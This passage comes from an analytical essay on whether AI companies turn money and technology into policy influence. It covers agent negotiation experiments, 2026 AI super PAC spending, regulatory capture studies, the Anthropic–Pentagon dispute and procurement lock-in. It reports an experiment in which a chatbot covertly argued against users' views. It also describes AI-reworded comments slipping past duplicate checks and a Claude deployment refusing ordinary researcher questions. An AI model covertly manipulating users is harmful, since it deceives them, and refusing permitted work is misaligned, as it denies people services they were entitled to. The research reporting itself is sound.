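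The agents understood the lists, and in their written reasoning they identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. But when only the seller had a list, the seller did worse than with no list, and the buyer did better. The seller's agent tended to give the buyer what they wanted without getting enough back. Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents write down, before every offer, what they would give and ask for. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the two sides valued.

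These results give reason to doubt that a supplier could profit much by having its agent study years of council minutes. The main exception is knowledge of the buyer's budget, which sellers' agents exploited easily in the simulated purchases. An agency would be wise to keep secret the most it would pay, and might also gain by naming a price first.

This weakness may not last. Cosentino and colleagues used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, and later models may already be better at using the information they have. If so, the side with more leverage will benefit. An agency with a credible second supplier would gain from better agents, while one that couldn't leave its vendor would pay more.

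### How public contracts and budgets differ

In the experiments, agents could haggle until both accepted a deal, but public purchasing rules often forbid such haggling. In a sealed tender, each vendor submits a price without seeing its rivals' prices, and officials score the bids by criteria they published in advance. A vendor's agent could help write the bid or estimate how low the price has to be, but it couldn't press the agency's agent for concessions over ten rounds. The rival bids would also limit the price, just as the $7.5 million alternative does in the contract example. The experiments are more relevant when only one vendor can do the work, or when an agency needs changes after signing a contract.

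An agency's agent also can't legally commit money that the legislature has not approved, which gives the agency a firm upper limit to cite in negotiations. But legislatures usually approve budgets in public. If a vendor reads that a state has set aside $10 million for a service, it has the same information that buyers' agents gave away when they revealed their budgets. Since agencies can't keep that number secret, they would need a rival bid or a reliable estimate of the vendor's costs to show that the price should be lower.

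Published contract prices help the buyer. A city that can see that thirty others pay $8 million for the same service doesn't need a strong AI agent to object to a price of $8.68 million. However, a vendor could sell every city a slightly different package, which would make the prices hard to compare. It might also refuse a discount to one city because the others would then demand it too.

Contests over the budget itself resemble these experiments even less. If a legislature has to choose between funding a public computing centre and giving tax breaks to private data centres, a majority of legislators decides. The companies can win without the computing centre's consent, the two sides aren't dividing a surplus, and neither can walk away to an outside option. AI agents might influence the decision through research or persuasion, but skill in haggling over prices is poor evidence of how well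 they would do that.

### An experiment that would test the claim

Researchers could test the claim more directly by recruiting purchasing officials and vendors' sales staff, giving each side an agent and asking them to negotiate a realistic public contract. Each side would know its own value or cost but not the other's, and would earn more for a better result. The researchers would randomly vary four things:

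- the strength of the agency's agent
- the strength of the vendor's agent
- whether the agency had an equivalent alternative at $7.5 million
- whether the two sides haggled freely, used sealed bids, or haggled and then needed approval from officials who could see what other agencies paid

An experiment should give the stronger agent a current frontier model and the weaker one an open-weight model released eight to ten months earlier, because that is about the lag an agency relying on open models might face. Most existing experiments instead compare large models with small ones, or models from different companies.

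The main result would be how many points of the surplus the vendor gained by using a stronger agent under each procedure. If it gained about 17 points under all of them, better agents would be a serious threat to public purchasing even where the usual protections worked. If the gain nearly disappeared with sealed bids or a second supplier, agencies should spend their money on keeping suppliers in competition. The researchers should also examine contract terms other than price, because a vendor might accept a lower price in return for automatic renewal or a high fee for exporting data.

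A field trial would take longer but be more convincing. A central purchasing agency with hundreds of contracts due for renewal could randomly give its negotiators a strong agent, a weak agent or none, and compare each new price with the old one. Vendors would have real money at stake and time to adapt, for example by upgrading their own agents or learning which instructions the agency used.

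## Whether AI companies turn money and technology into policy influence

AI companies can influence policy by spending money, as other industries do, or by using AI systems to persuade voters and officials. The fourth premise of the argument for corporate dominance is that companies turn their gains into rules that favor them, so the argument holds only if at least one of these methods works. Spending has the longer record, and the 2026 US elections were a large and very public test of it.

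### Two networks with different aims

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy before the midterm elections of November 2026. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, one of the two networks, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

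Public First wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million in February to a related nonprofit, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Public First and its rival network both promote AI and accept some rules, such as protections for children online. They mainly disagree over whether federal law should override state law.

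| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on state AI laws | A national rulebook should override them | They should stand unless federal safeguards are adequate |
| Money spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending figures and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Other counts are lower, and a tracker that Stan cites puts all AI super PAC spending on House and Senate seats at $79 million. Public First's own total may include spending that the tracker doesn't cover.

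Pledges and donations add up to more than was spent. In April 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By June it had raised a little over $75 million, according to Michigan Public. It spent $54 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, which also adds up to about $75 million. Much of the announced money therefore either never arrived or went to things these totals leave out. Anthropic's $20 million donation may never become election spending, because the company barred its use in elections, as Sledge points out in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

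Broader counts of tech money give higher totals. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, but he has many political interests besides AI.

Lobbying continues between elections. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them. The count indicates how much effort companies put into lobbying at the time, but it doesn't measure whether that effort influenced policy.

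### What happened in the 2026 elections

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

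The side that spent less got the result it wanted, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noticed that Leading the Future hadn't celebrated, and suspected that the group knew it wasn't responsible for the result. The attack may still have worked as a warning, because any state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising in a later campaign.

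After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to the network. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries but by late October had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had predicted that the biggest spending would come in the autumn.

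The largest late spending went to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Estimates of how much groups linked to Leading the Future spent on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", even though Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

Public First's record was also mixed. Its successes included Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws and will sit in Congress. But it also spent $960,000 on an Alabama Republican who lost, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

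White's overall count looks much worse for the tech industry. The side with crypto or AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. But the count is weak evidence about AI money, because more than $64 million of the $74.7 million that the losing campaigns received was crypto money in a single Senate race in Ohio.

Voters had meanwhile turned against AI. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, predicted that on AI, members of Congress would fear voters more than the industry's spending, according to the syndicated report in NDTV Profit.

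The backlash is hard to separate from a good year for Democrats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe both a rejection of Silicon Valley's donors and a national swing that let Democrats win in places they had not expected to. Most Republicans in the closest races lost, regardless of which AI network had supported them. Graham might have lost even with no data centres in the state.

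### Why wins and losses are weak evidence of influence

Leading the Future's 41 wins out of 48 look impressive until one asks how many of those candidates would have won anyway. Suppose each had an 85 percent chance of winning with no help at all:

48 × 0.85 ≈ 41

A group that changed no election results would then have the same record. The 85 percent figure is invented, but many of the seats were safe, and White describes backing likely winners as a deliberate strategy, which earns goodwill from future legislators and raises the group's success rate. In 2024 a crypto group endorsed 39 candidates, 27 of whom had at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

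Even where money helped a candidate win, voters may not have been choosing an AI policy. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement from Leading the Future's Republican arm that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and never explicitly mentioned AI. The group spent about $372,000 on it, and Gober won the nomination. His win does not show that voters endorsed light regulation of AI, though he may now feel obliged to the group.

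Some election winners have backed AI rules despite industry money or political pressure. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida. He then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia refused to drop an AI transparency bill under White House pressure. He made AI money an issue in his campaign for the state Senate and won.

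A politician who votes the way donors want may not be doing so because of the money. Jimmy Panetta, a Californian Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, wants federal legislation to protect American innovation, but he may have received the support because he already held that view. The same uncertainty applies to Campaign Legal Center's argument that AI companies' donations to the incoming Trump administration brought them clear returns. The administration was probably sympathetic to the companies before they donated, and the donations may have bought access, a change of policy or nothing.

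Money could also matter a great deal without producing many wins, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. A federal bill has to get through the House, the Senate and the president, and most need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. An industry with 41 reliable Senate votes can therefore block most bills, including those now before Congress. But overriding state laws would also take an act of Congress, so if each network can block the other, the states keep their powers, which suits Public First better than Leading the Future.

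### What studies of regulatory capture can show

Researchers use the term regulatory capture for something narrower than influence. Under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, capture occurs only when industry influence causes a policy to go against the public interest. This excludes cases where a company persuades a regulator to adopt a sensible rule, as well as bad laws that no company asked for.

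In early 2024 Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. In 15 of them, the experts said that AI companies influenced policy through agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials pay attention to. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly about rules that were too weak or never arrived.

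An older theory of capture predicts the opposite, that large firms will ask for demanding rules to keep smaller competitors out. People who distrust Anthropic's support for stricter rules often have this in mind. Ball doubts that technology firms behave this way and says they have more often turned existing rules to their advantage than asked for new barriers. Public First's aims don't settle whether the theory applies, since a company can sincerely want a safety law that also hurts its rivals.

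The interviews also showed why capture is hard to prove. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, interviewees named 14 goals, including preventing harm, encouraging innovation and protecting privacy. A weak law could therefore look like capture to someone who puts safety first but good policy to someone who puts innovation first.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to count the instances of regulatory capture reported in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over markets, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two researchers read each article and marked the mechanisms it reported. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. Companies or officials often justified the behaviour by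 saying that regulation stifles innovation or creates red tape.

The count depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles taken from a collection that experts had shared with each other because it concerned regulation and capture. It appeared in 3 percent of the other 75, which were Reuters reports from periods around three international AI summits. Neither percentage estimates how often AI companies lobby, because most lobbying never makes the news.

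It also depends on judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles, and in 35 they had none in common. They then talked through their disagreements and dropped any instance they could not agree on. This makes the final list more careful, but a different team might have produced a different one.

Many of the 27 mechanisms, such as exaggerating what AI can do and complaining in public about unfair rules, are attempts at influence that may not succeed. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, these would count only if they led to a worse policy, and Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure such effects. The study is most useful as a guide to where to look for influence. It suggests, for example, that investigators who study only lobbying registers will miss companies that ignore existing laws and then argue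 about what those laws mean.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and consider them before issuing the final version. Companies know more about their own AI systems than officials do, so one might expect them to overwhelm regulators with technical research.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found no sign of this in 40 federal consultations on AI. They removed very short comments and mass mailings, which left 2,664 comments, and used AI to extract the sources each one cited. Businesses sent more of these comments than any other type of organisation but, at equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, campaign groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles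 at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Trade associations partly make up for this. They often represent the same companies, and they cited laws more than three times as often as the companies did. A firm may therefore describe its own experience in one comment while its association makes the legal argument in another.

Organisations of every kind also cited themselves. Of these, 38 organisations, including 13 campaign groups and 10 businesses, produced 55 percent of all self-citations. The risk that a few organisations will fill the record with their own research therefore extends beyond industry.

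Citation counts don't measure who changed a regulator's mind. An official might learn more from one sentence about how a company tests its models than from thirty references, and companies can make their case in private meetings. Earlier research on US rulemaking, which Tran and colleagues review, has mixed findings. Some studies find that businesses affect final rules more than other commenters do, while a study of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

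*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much public comments influence US regulation. It used AI to match claims in 42.3 million comments, sent by people and organisations to 44 agencies since 2016, with the text of proposed and final rules. When a comment matched a provision that the agency had rewritten, the agency had adopted the comment's wording 11 percent of the time. For provisions that were new in the final rule, the share was 26 percent. These matches don't prove that the comments caused the changes, since the agency may have already planned them or heard the same thing from someone else. Still, comments appear to matter enough to give companies a reason to use AI on them.

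### AI-written comments

An organisation could use AI to write thousands of different comments and make a small campaign look like a large public movement. But campaigns can also flood a consultation without AI. In 2017 the US communications regulator received about 25 million comments on its internet rules, many of them duplicates sent by mass campaigns.

Agencies and researchers can easily find copied text. Tran and colleagues removed comments that were more than 90 percent alike, and Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical ones. A campaign whose AI agents reworded every comment could get past both checks. To confirm such a campaign, an agency would need stronger evidence than a suspicious writing style, such as the sender's records or statements from people whose names were on comments they never sent.

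Disguised comments might achieve little even if they go undetected. Research cited by Tran and colleagues found that mass campaigns have had little measurable influence on final rules, and officials say they value data and technical suggestions. A company would probably gain more by using an AI agent to write one excellent comment than ten thousand ordinary ones. Small organisations could gain even more, because they are less likely to have lawyers who can do the same work.

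Anyone relying on AI feedback about proposed rules would have to check what it left out. Spangher and colleagues asked AI models how proposed rules should change and compared the answers with human comments. Only 18 to 30 percent of the AI feedback matched points that human commenters had made. It was also more general, with fewer citations and little personal experience. Most models' feedback matched government and industry comments most often and labour unions' comments least often. In the most lopsided results, a model's feedback covered 68 percent of the claims made by government commenters but as little as 26 percent of those made by unions.

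If many citizens let a chatbot draft their comments, the public record could shift towards the views of government and business without anyone planning it. At least seven federal agencies use AI to help analyse the comments they receive. If their tools also favour those views, the agencies could be most likely to overlook the most unusual objections.

### Whether AI systems can change people's minds

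AI systems can be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions at changing opinions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The more worrying possibility for politics is that a company could build a bias into a chatbot that people use for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot argued against the user's view without revealing that it was set up to do so. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a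 single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

The difference suggests that AI persuasion depends on getting people to discuss an issue. Researchers can arrange that, but a company with an unpopular cause may find it difficult, since few voters who dislike data centres will volunteer for a long conversation with a data-centre company's chatbot. Hidden persuasion doesn't need volunteers, but its effect is much smaller. A one-point shift could still decide a close referendum if a chatbot with millions of users pushed all of them the same way, but the company would be risking its reputation, and perhaps its business, for a small effect.

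Neither experiment involved legislators or regulators, who hear from both sides, have staff to check what they are told, and answer to voters or superiors. An AI system that changes a citizen's opinion of a policy might have much less effect on an official who has worked on that policy for years. It might have more effect if the official is short of time and relies on the system for a summary.

### Agents that speak for the public

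The same technology could give the public a stronger voice. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a small version of the AI political proxies that some writers propose. They asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety, using three methods:

- taking part in a discussion themselves, with four AI agents playing other members of the public
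- giving an interview to an AI agent, which then represented them in the discussion
- giving an interview to a single AI system, which wrote the budget without any discussion

People liked taking part themselves best, rating it 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI system. They thought an agent was about as fair as speaking for themselves. An agent could be useful where people can't take part directly, such as when there are hundreds of consultations or the subject needs training to understand.

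The participants' satisfaction doesn't show that they had any power. Each discussion included only one real person, and no government or company had to follow the budget. Some felt their agent had given in too easily, and four in five were at least moderately worried that somebody could manipulate such a system.

In nearly 6,000 discussions between AI agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues measured each agent's influence by how close the group's budget came to what its person wanted. Agents had more influence if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for exact numbers, or if they spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four rival models, and those on Mistral Large had the least.

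A company in such a forum could discover these tricks by running thousands of practice discussions, much as a vendor can refine its negotiating agent's instructions, but a citizen who gave one short interview could not. The organisers could reduce this advantage by giving everyone the same model, limiting message length and randomising the speaking order. These rules would work only in a forum they controlled, and a company could still lobby the officials who received the result.

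### What would show that AI adds to the power of money

AI would strengthen the influence that companies' money already buys if it let them change more policy with the same budget and helped them more than it helped unions, campaign groups and public bodies. If AI made everyone's comments on proposed policies equally good, companies would spend less on lawyers but have no more influence than before.

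Researchers could test this in federal rulemaking. They could recruit companies, unions and small campaign groups that planned to comment on proposed rules, and give a random half of each type a strong AI agent and training in using it. The other half would prepare their comments as usual. The researchers would record in advance which changes each organisation wanted, then count how many appeared in the final rule, using a matching method like the one in *DOCKET*.

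If AI agents doubled the success of small groups and did nothing for companies that already employ good lawyers, AI would be narrowing the gap. If companies gained most, perhaps because they had better data to give their agents, the fear of corporate AI would be much better supported. The experiment would take years because agencies are slow to finish rules, and by then many organisations in the comparison group would be using AI too. Agencies could get a rougher answer sooner by asking everyone who comments to say whether and how they used AI.

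Legislation is harder to study because researchers cannot assign campaign money at random. They could record candidates' positions on AI from before the super PACs chose whom to support, then compare the later votes of legislators who received money with those of similar legislators who did not. With only a few dozen candidates on each side, this comparison could not detect a small effect. A large effect might be visible if legislators who had favoured state AI laws before receiving money voted to override them afterwards.

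## Government dependence on AI suppliers, and the purchasing rules proposed

AI suppliers can refuse the terms a government demands when it buys their products. The most serious test so far of which side prevails began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no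 technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

The two sides then discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a new term allowing it and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

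The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier setting such limits at all. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the military. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception, which would work poorly in the middle of a battle. He also feared that a hostile supplier could alter the model's behaviour. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that military operations become less certain if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses.

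On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, allowing six months for those that needed to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

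The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws that Mayer Brown (2026) identifies. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers from its national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) lets federal agencies exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts. Talks had not quite ended, and on 4 March Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging the two designations in different courts.

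| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Must the Pentagon suspect malice? | Yes | No, the ability to disrupt operations is enough |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No | Yes, given the urgency |
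| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. Both cover sabotage, but FASCSA also covers the risk that somebody may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the appeals court held that manipulation need not be malicious. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the appeals court did not dispute the California finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that FASCSA, too, required a bad motive.

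The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Judge Rita Lin in California relied on posts by Trump and Hegseth that attacked the company's attitude and ideology, and on the fact that the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years without raising a security concern. The majority in Washington saw a failed negotiation over a term the Pentagon considered essential. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

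There was little evidence for that danger. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, according to the California court, and Anthropic fixed the problem. By then the Pentagon had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems. It argued instead that Anthropic could train a future version to misbehave. Lin replied, correctly, that many suppliers could do the same with an update, but that also gives a government reason to worry about all of them.

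Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

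Contractors' obligations are unclear. The National Law Review advises them to treat the exclusion as binding, but Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. The Pentagon did post such an order that month against the Chinese developer DeepSeek under the same law, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

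In an interview on 20 November, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael repeated that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that the company's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. According to the California court's account of the negotiations, Anthropic refused to give way on only two uses, both narrower than the ones he described.

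### Which side had the leverage

People who fear corporate AI can point out that a private company refused a contract term that the world's most powerful military wanted, and that the military then took months to replace the company's product. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In the meantime, the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran. A spokesperson told MeriTalk only after the September ruling that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*).

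The replacement was less difficult than the delay suggests. Lin had suspended the Section 3252 designation and the wider bans in late March, and the Pentagon may have seen little reason to hurry during a war. Some civilian agencies moved much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems within a week. A chatbot is easier to remove than a model that other software depends on, and a quick removal does not show that the agencies worked as well as before.

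The other reading is that the government won, because it excluded a leading developer from military work and still had other suppliers. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed with eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, to use their AI on classified systems.

The Pentagon's own spending gave it little of this power. Spread evenly over two years, its $200 million agreement would have brought Anthropic $25 million a quarter, about 0.25 percent of what the company spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was far larger. The company told the California court that the designation and the wider restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about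 being associated with it. Even so, the government could not make Anthropic change the two limits, and the company went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion.

Few other public bodies could do the same. A city whose only permit-software supplier refuses a term has no national security law to invoke and may have no second supplier. The federal government used its leverage to remove limits that many citizens might want on surveillance and weapons. Greater leverage therefore helps public-interest AI only if the agency uses it in the public's interest.

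Using such powers could also discourage companies from selling to the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether supply chain risks now include a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government that doesn't pay. If suppliers fear being designated, some will charge more or stop bidding, and the government will have fewer alternatives the next time it disagrees with one. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. But eight companies had reached agreements with the Pentagon by May, which suggests that the effect was not yet large.

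### Policy made in contracts

Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, think who won the argument matters less than the fact that it took place in a contract negotiation. Federal rulemaking is open to public comment, and the career civil servants who do most of the work can object if political appointees want something unlawful. Contract negotiations have few of these protections. Goodwin and Salem argue that as agencies hand more decisions to AI systems, how an agency buys and configures a system increasingly determines the agency's policy, and the public has no say in it.

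The Anthropic dispute fits this description well. Hegseth introduced the "any lawful use" requirement for all Pentagon AI contracts in a January 2026 memorandum. Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance from December 2025 to March 2026. Hegseth gave his ultimatum at a February meeting. Goodwin and Salem find it worrying that a company's resolve, not a law, kept the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons. A different company could have agreed, as others apparently did.

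Their argument fits what happened next less well. Newspapers had covered the dispute since January, and after the Pentagon punished Anthropic, two courts publicly reviewed its reasons for doing so. But most contract terms never lead to a lawsuit. If either side had quietly accepted the other's terms, few people outside the two organisations would have known which uses were allowed.

### How dependence builds up

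A supplier gains power over an agency when leaving becomes expensive. Suppose a rival offers an equally good service for $1 million a year, but moving to it would cost the agency $1.5 million once. Over a three-year contract, the present supplier can charge up to $1.5 million a year before it makes sense to leave:

highest price = rival's price + (cost of moving ÷ years of the contract)

$1 million + ($1.5 million ÷ 3) = $1.5 million

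Switching models is costly partly because an agency connects a model to its case files, email and payment systems, and would have to rebuild and retest those connections for another. Sometimes an agency doesn't know that it depends on a model. Goodwin and Salem point out that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon all build Claude into products that federal agencies use. Programmers also write software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and afterwards nobody can reliably tell which parts of the code it wrote. On the Monday after Trump's order, the health department was still telling its staff to work out what depended on Claude and what could replace it.

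Switching suppliers is also harder if the agency's records, search indexes or conversation histories are in a format that only the current supplier's software can read. If the supplier has adapted a closed model to the agency's work, the agency usually can't take that version with it. Staff skills are a less visible obstacle. Caseworkers learn which questions a model answers well and when to distrust it, and engineers write long instructions suited to how it behaves. Different companies' models bargained very differently in Liang and Xu's experiments, so instructions refined on one model may work badly on another.

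A low introductory price encourages an agency to take on these costs before it has thought about switching suppliers. If the supplier in the example spent $800,000 to provide a free first year, it could recover that over the next three by charging $500,000 a year more than its rival. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, warned that the 2025 federal deals offering ChatGPT and Claude for $1 would speed up adoption and make the government reliant on two companies, leaving it exposed if either suffered a breach or breakdown. She saw the deals as a transfer of power to the companies, whatever the price.

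The government itself caused the first big interruption. The GSA, the central purchasing agency, withdrew all Anthropic models from its shared AI platform on 27 February 2026, the day of Trump's order. The platform also carries other companies' models, so its users still had access to AI.

Usage-based prices have since replaced the near-free ones for ChatGPT and Claude. Agencies still get large discounts, so the change is not evidence that suppliers have begun to exploit lock-in. Several companies offered near-free deals at the same time, which probably limited lock-in because an agency could try two or three products before it built anything on one. There will be stronger evidence of how locked in agencies are when the remaining discounts end and they either pay more, switch suppliers or use less.

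### The rules in force and the rules proposed

Rules for buying AI can make it easier for governments to switch suppliers, keep a competing supplier available, or limit what the government and its supplier can demand of each other. Most of the important rules are recent.

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22, a purchasing memorandum from the US budget office | In force, for new solicitations since October 2025 | Federal agencies, except for national security systems |
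| M-26-04, the budget office's "unbiased AI" memorandum | In force since December 2025 | Federal agencies buying language models, except for national security systems |
| Pentagon contract templates for M-26-04 | In force since October 2026 | Pentagon purchasing officials, who may adapt them |
| GSA contract clause on AI | Draft published in March 2026 | Companies selling AI through the GSA's main supplier schedule |
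| EU model contract clauses for AI | Available since 2023, revised in 2025, voluntary | Any public buyer that adopts them |
| Switching rules in the EU's Data Act | In force since September 2025 | Cloud providers and their customers |
| Limits on military AI modelled on Section 889 | Proposed | Pentagon contractors |
| Senate bill on large Pentagon AI contractors | Proposed in October 2026 | The Pentagon and its largest AI suppliers |

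M-25-22 deals most directly with lock-in. It requires agencies to seek contract terms that make data and models portable, transfer knowledge to the agency, and set clear licences and transparent prices. It also bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. The GSA announced the $1 deals in August 2025, shortly before these requirements began to apply to new solicitations.

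In the example, terms like these might cut the cost of moving from $1.5 million to $600,000. The most the supplier could charge would then fall from $1.5 million to $1.2 million a year:

$1 million + ($0.6 million ÷ 3) = $1.2 million

The agency would gain even if it never moved, as long as the supplier believed it could. But the supplier might charge for exports and documentation, and the agency would have to pay staff to check that the exported files work. If this cost more than $300,000 a year, the terms would not be worth having on price alone, though they might still be worth having as insurance against a sudden loss of service like the one on 27 February.

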